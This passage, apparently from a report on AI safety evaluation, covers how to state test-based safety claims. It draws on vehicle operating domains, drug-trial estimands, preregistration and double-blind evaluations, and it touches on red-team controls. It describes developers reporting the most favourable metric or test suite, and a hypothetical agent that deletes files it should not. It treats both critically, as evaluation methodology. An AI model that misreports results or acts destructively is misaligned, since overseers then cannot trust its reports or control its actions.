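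An executive without statistical training could look up a row in this table, but might easily misuse it. A developer who chooses the column after seeing the result can pick 1 in 100 and make a stronger claim. A tenfold fall in the odds means that someone who thought the system had a 50% chance of being unsafe should now think 9%, and someone who started at 90% should now think 47%, but it sounds like "ten times safer".

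The ladder is also valid only if the prompts came from the right population. A chatbot that passes 10,000 English prompts qualifies for the strongest claim in the table, a hundredfold fall in the odds, for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, even if it fails every prompt in Swahili. Non-specialists can therefore use the ladder only if someone chooses the column before the test and adds a sentence about the population the prompts came from.

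The 22-field form needs a specialist, and it has no field for the uncertainty in a detection rate. In the illustrative red-team claim, four of five teams found the planted fault, so the form would show a detection rate of 80%. If the same procedure finds harm in at most 10% of acceptable models, five null results would divide the odds that the system is unsafe by at least 1,800. But with only five teams, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate goes down to 28%, and at that rate the same results would divide the odds by only about 3.

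The form also uses the letter m for both the number of answers per prompt and, in the formula that corrects for similar prompts, the average size of a group of prompts. A developer who collects one answer per prompt might enter 1 in the formula, which would remove the correction. For 520 prompts in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, the form would then show 520 effective prompts instead of 153.

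Kaur's form also lacks separate fields for the scoring rule, the date and how the tester chose the prompts. It suits an auditor's appendix better than the claim itself. But one field needs a decision maker's input, because the strength of evidence required depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. A regulator can make that judgment without statistics, and shouldn't leave it to the developer.

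### Declaring where a system may operate

Regulators of self-driving vehicles already require manufacturers to declare the conditions that a safety claim covers, known as the *operational design domain*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines this as the "operating conditions under which a given ADS is specifically designed to function", where ADS means automated driving system. The conditions can include weather, place, time of day, and the kinds of road and traffic.

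A manufacturer seeking EU approval must describe this domain, how it selected its test scenarios, and how the vehicle stays safe when conditions exceed the domain. Even the regulation's definition of unreasonable risk depends on the domain, because it compares the vehicle with a human-driven one in similar situations *within* that domain. (This is the 2022 wording, and the European Commission adapted several definitions in March 2026.)

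The idea has spread beyond the EU. The international standard *Road Vehicles* provides a common classification of operating conditions and a format for describing them. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the draft regulations required manufacturers to define the operating domain, monitor vehicles in use and report safety-relevant events to the authorities.

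The vehicle also has to enforce the limit. According to guidance from the University of York, it should detect when the conditions no longer hold, then hand control to a human driver or bring itself to a state of minimum risk.

Chatbot developers could copy part of this. A developer that has tested only in English and Spanish could state that its safety claim covers only those languages and have the product decline requests in any other. The refusals would protect a buyer who never reads the caveat. Developers could similarly limit conversation length or the files an agent can open.

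But a chatbot can't detect a user's intentions the way a vehicle can detect fog. A nurse and a poisoner may ask the same question about a lethal dose, and attackers will try to make their requests look like they belong in the domain. A declared domain is therefore most useful against accidental failures.

The domain also doesn't specify how common each condition is. A vehicle approved for both dry roads and rain may have done nearly all its test driving in the dry, so the manufacturer needs to report the mix of conditions in the test as well as the domain.

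### Defining the estimand before the test

Drug researchers specify the population before a trial begins. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes guidelines for drug regulators to adopt, sets out the method in its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019). Researchers have to specify the treatments they will compare, the patient population, the outcome they will record for each patient, and the summary figure they will use to compare the groups. They do this before designing the trial because the question should determine which data they collect.

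They must also plan for *intercurrent events*, which happen after treatment starts and affect what the outcome means or whether it exists. For example, a patient may stop taking the drug, switch to another one, or die.

Suppose an AI agent attempts 100 tasks in a test. It completes 85 safely, deletes something it shouldn't in 5, and crashes in 10. The failure rate is 5% if the tester treats crashes as harmless, 5.6% if the tester leaves them out, and 15% if the tester counts them as failures. These rates measure different things, so a developer who sees the results before choosing which rate to report can pick the most favorable one.

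ICH lets researchers handle such events in several ways, as long as they make their choice clear. They can count the event as a bad outcome, or estimate what would have happened without it. A chatbot developer faces the same choice when a filter interrupts a harmful conversation. If the question is about the product, the filter's intervention is part of the result. If it is about the model alone, the developer has to test the model with the filter off.

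The guideline warns against comparing only the patients who experienced an event, because the patients who stop taking one drug may differ from those who stop taking another. The same problem arises if a tester compares two agents only on the tasks that each one finished, because an agent that crashes on the hard tasks would then be judged on easier ones.

An AI developer that names the intended population for its safety claim would still need an assumption linking its test results to that population. Clinical trials need one too, because naming a population doesn't make the enrolled patients resemble it. Randomly assigning those patients to treatments lets researchers compare the treatments fairly within the trial, but the survival rates still depend on who enrolled.

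Specialists also find the framework difficult. In December 2025, six years after ICH adopted it, Fletcher, Wright and colleagues (2025) were still compiling topics that needed clarification, in a document also titled *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*. AI developers could adopt the four basic choices and the rule about making them early without the rest of the framework.

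### Preventing flattering choices

A developer can describe its data in full and still mislead readers by choosing favourable data. Suppose it runs five equally hard suites of 500 prompts each on a chatbot that fails 2% of the time. If it publishes only the best result, the reported failure rate will be about 1.3% on average, just by chance. If some suites are easier than others, the gap from the true rate will be larger.

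Kaur recommends that, before making a decision, developers publicly register the kinds of harm, the failure rates they want to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria. Outsiders could then see whether a published result came from the original plan. A developer could still try several test suites privately and register the one it already knew to be favourable.

Having an independent party choose the data removes that opportunity. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that questions remain about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. An evaluator that depends on a developer for access or income may hesitate to choose a test the developer would dislike. A customer that supplies its own data has less reason to be lenient, and those data are more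 likely to resemble how it uses the system.

### Keeping the test items secret

A claim can describe the test data without reproducing them. This addresses a common objection to disclosure, that developers may train on published test items. The illustrative claim about the assistant includes who wrote the prompts, how many there were and what they covered, but not the prompts themselves. The developer can also publish a few examples and leave them out of later tests.

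This doesn't help if the developer wrote the test items, because it can still train on them. Blind tests hide the items from the developer too. In July 2026, NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) announced a voluntary programme in which outside organisations supply unpublished datasets and tasks, and NIST runs developers' models on them. NIST plans to publish the dataset, task, model, metric, and scores with their uncertainty.

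The programme launched with only three tests and results from one model. Its first subjects are quantum dots, genomic data and events in videos, so it doesn't yet test whether chatbots give harmful answers. NIST plans to expand it in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks, datasets and subject areas. NIST's *AITE FAQ* warns readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

Blind tests are harder to run when the model is also secret. If an evaluator sends its prompts to the developer's servers, the developer might see them, and if the developer hands over the model, it risks losing intellectual property. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe how Google DeepMind avoided both risks by running the test in a sealed computing environment. Neither side could look inside it, and cryptographic checks confirmed that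 the prompts and the model stayed private.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, an older and smaller model. The evaluator AVERI used unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. OpenMined, whose software coordinated the tests, took part in a 2024 trial between Anthropic and the UK institute, but that trial used only public material.

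Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In the pilot, Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. OpenAI found that its grader was wrongly failing permitted translations only because its staff could investigate the low score. A blind test therefore needs someone other than the developer to check a sample of the grading. A secret test set can be as unrepresentative as a public one, so its owner should still publish how it chose the items.

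### Caveats that nobody reads

Readers may skip a paragraph of conditions, which is a serious problem. Anthropic's warning about absolute audit scores, for example, appeared in the body of its card for Claude Opus 5 but not in its announcement. A developer can reduce the problem by describing the test data in the sentence that states the result, where a journalist or a chatbot is more likely to copy the description. "Passed 990 of 1,000 single prompts written by our staff" is harder to turn into "99% safe" than a bare percentage followed by a footnote.

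Two contrasting results in the same sentence should work better still. A reader who sees 99% for single prompts beside 85% for long conversations can tell that the figure depends on the data, without knowing any statistics. Someone could still quote only the 99%, but they would have to leave out part of the sentence. For the contrast, the developer should choose conditions that users are likely to meet and that it expects the system to handle badly, because a mild contrast would make the system look more consistent than it is.

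There is less evidence on whether such wording would change decisions. Peters and colleagues measured how readers interpret scientific conclusions, but didn't ask them to choose an AI system. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and people in policy roles while developing their evaluation records, and found that different readers needed different details. They now offer separate views of the records for research and policy readers, but interviews can't show whether either view leads to better decisions. Developers could test their wording by giving some buyers the short claim and others the full claim, then asking both groups what failure rate they expect and whether they would buy.

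### The cost of a complete claim

Most of the ten parts take almost no extra work, because a developer that has run a test already knows the version, the date, the counts and the scoring rule. Kaur similarly argues that completing the 22-field form is mostly a matter of reporting. But some fields need a positive control or a comparison with real attacks, which many developers would have to run as extra tests.

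Reuel and colleagues observe that checklists take a lot of effort, duplicate work that developers have already done for their system cards, and have seldom been widely adopted. They address this by collecting details automatically from existing records and accepting incomplete entries. This works for details such as settings and scores, but a program can't recover a linking assumption that nobody wrote down.

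Whether to include the most laborious parts should depend on what is at stake. A recipe site doesn't need a positive control for its chatbot. In the illustrative red-team claim, the control took 400 hours, the same as the attack on the real system. If the control's five teams had attacked the real system instead, and had also failed, the upper limit on the next team's chance of success would have fallen from 45% to 26%. But the developer would then have had no evidence that teams like these can find a fault when there is one.
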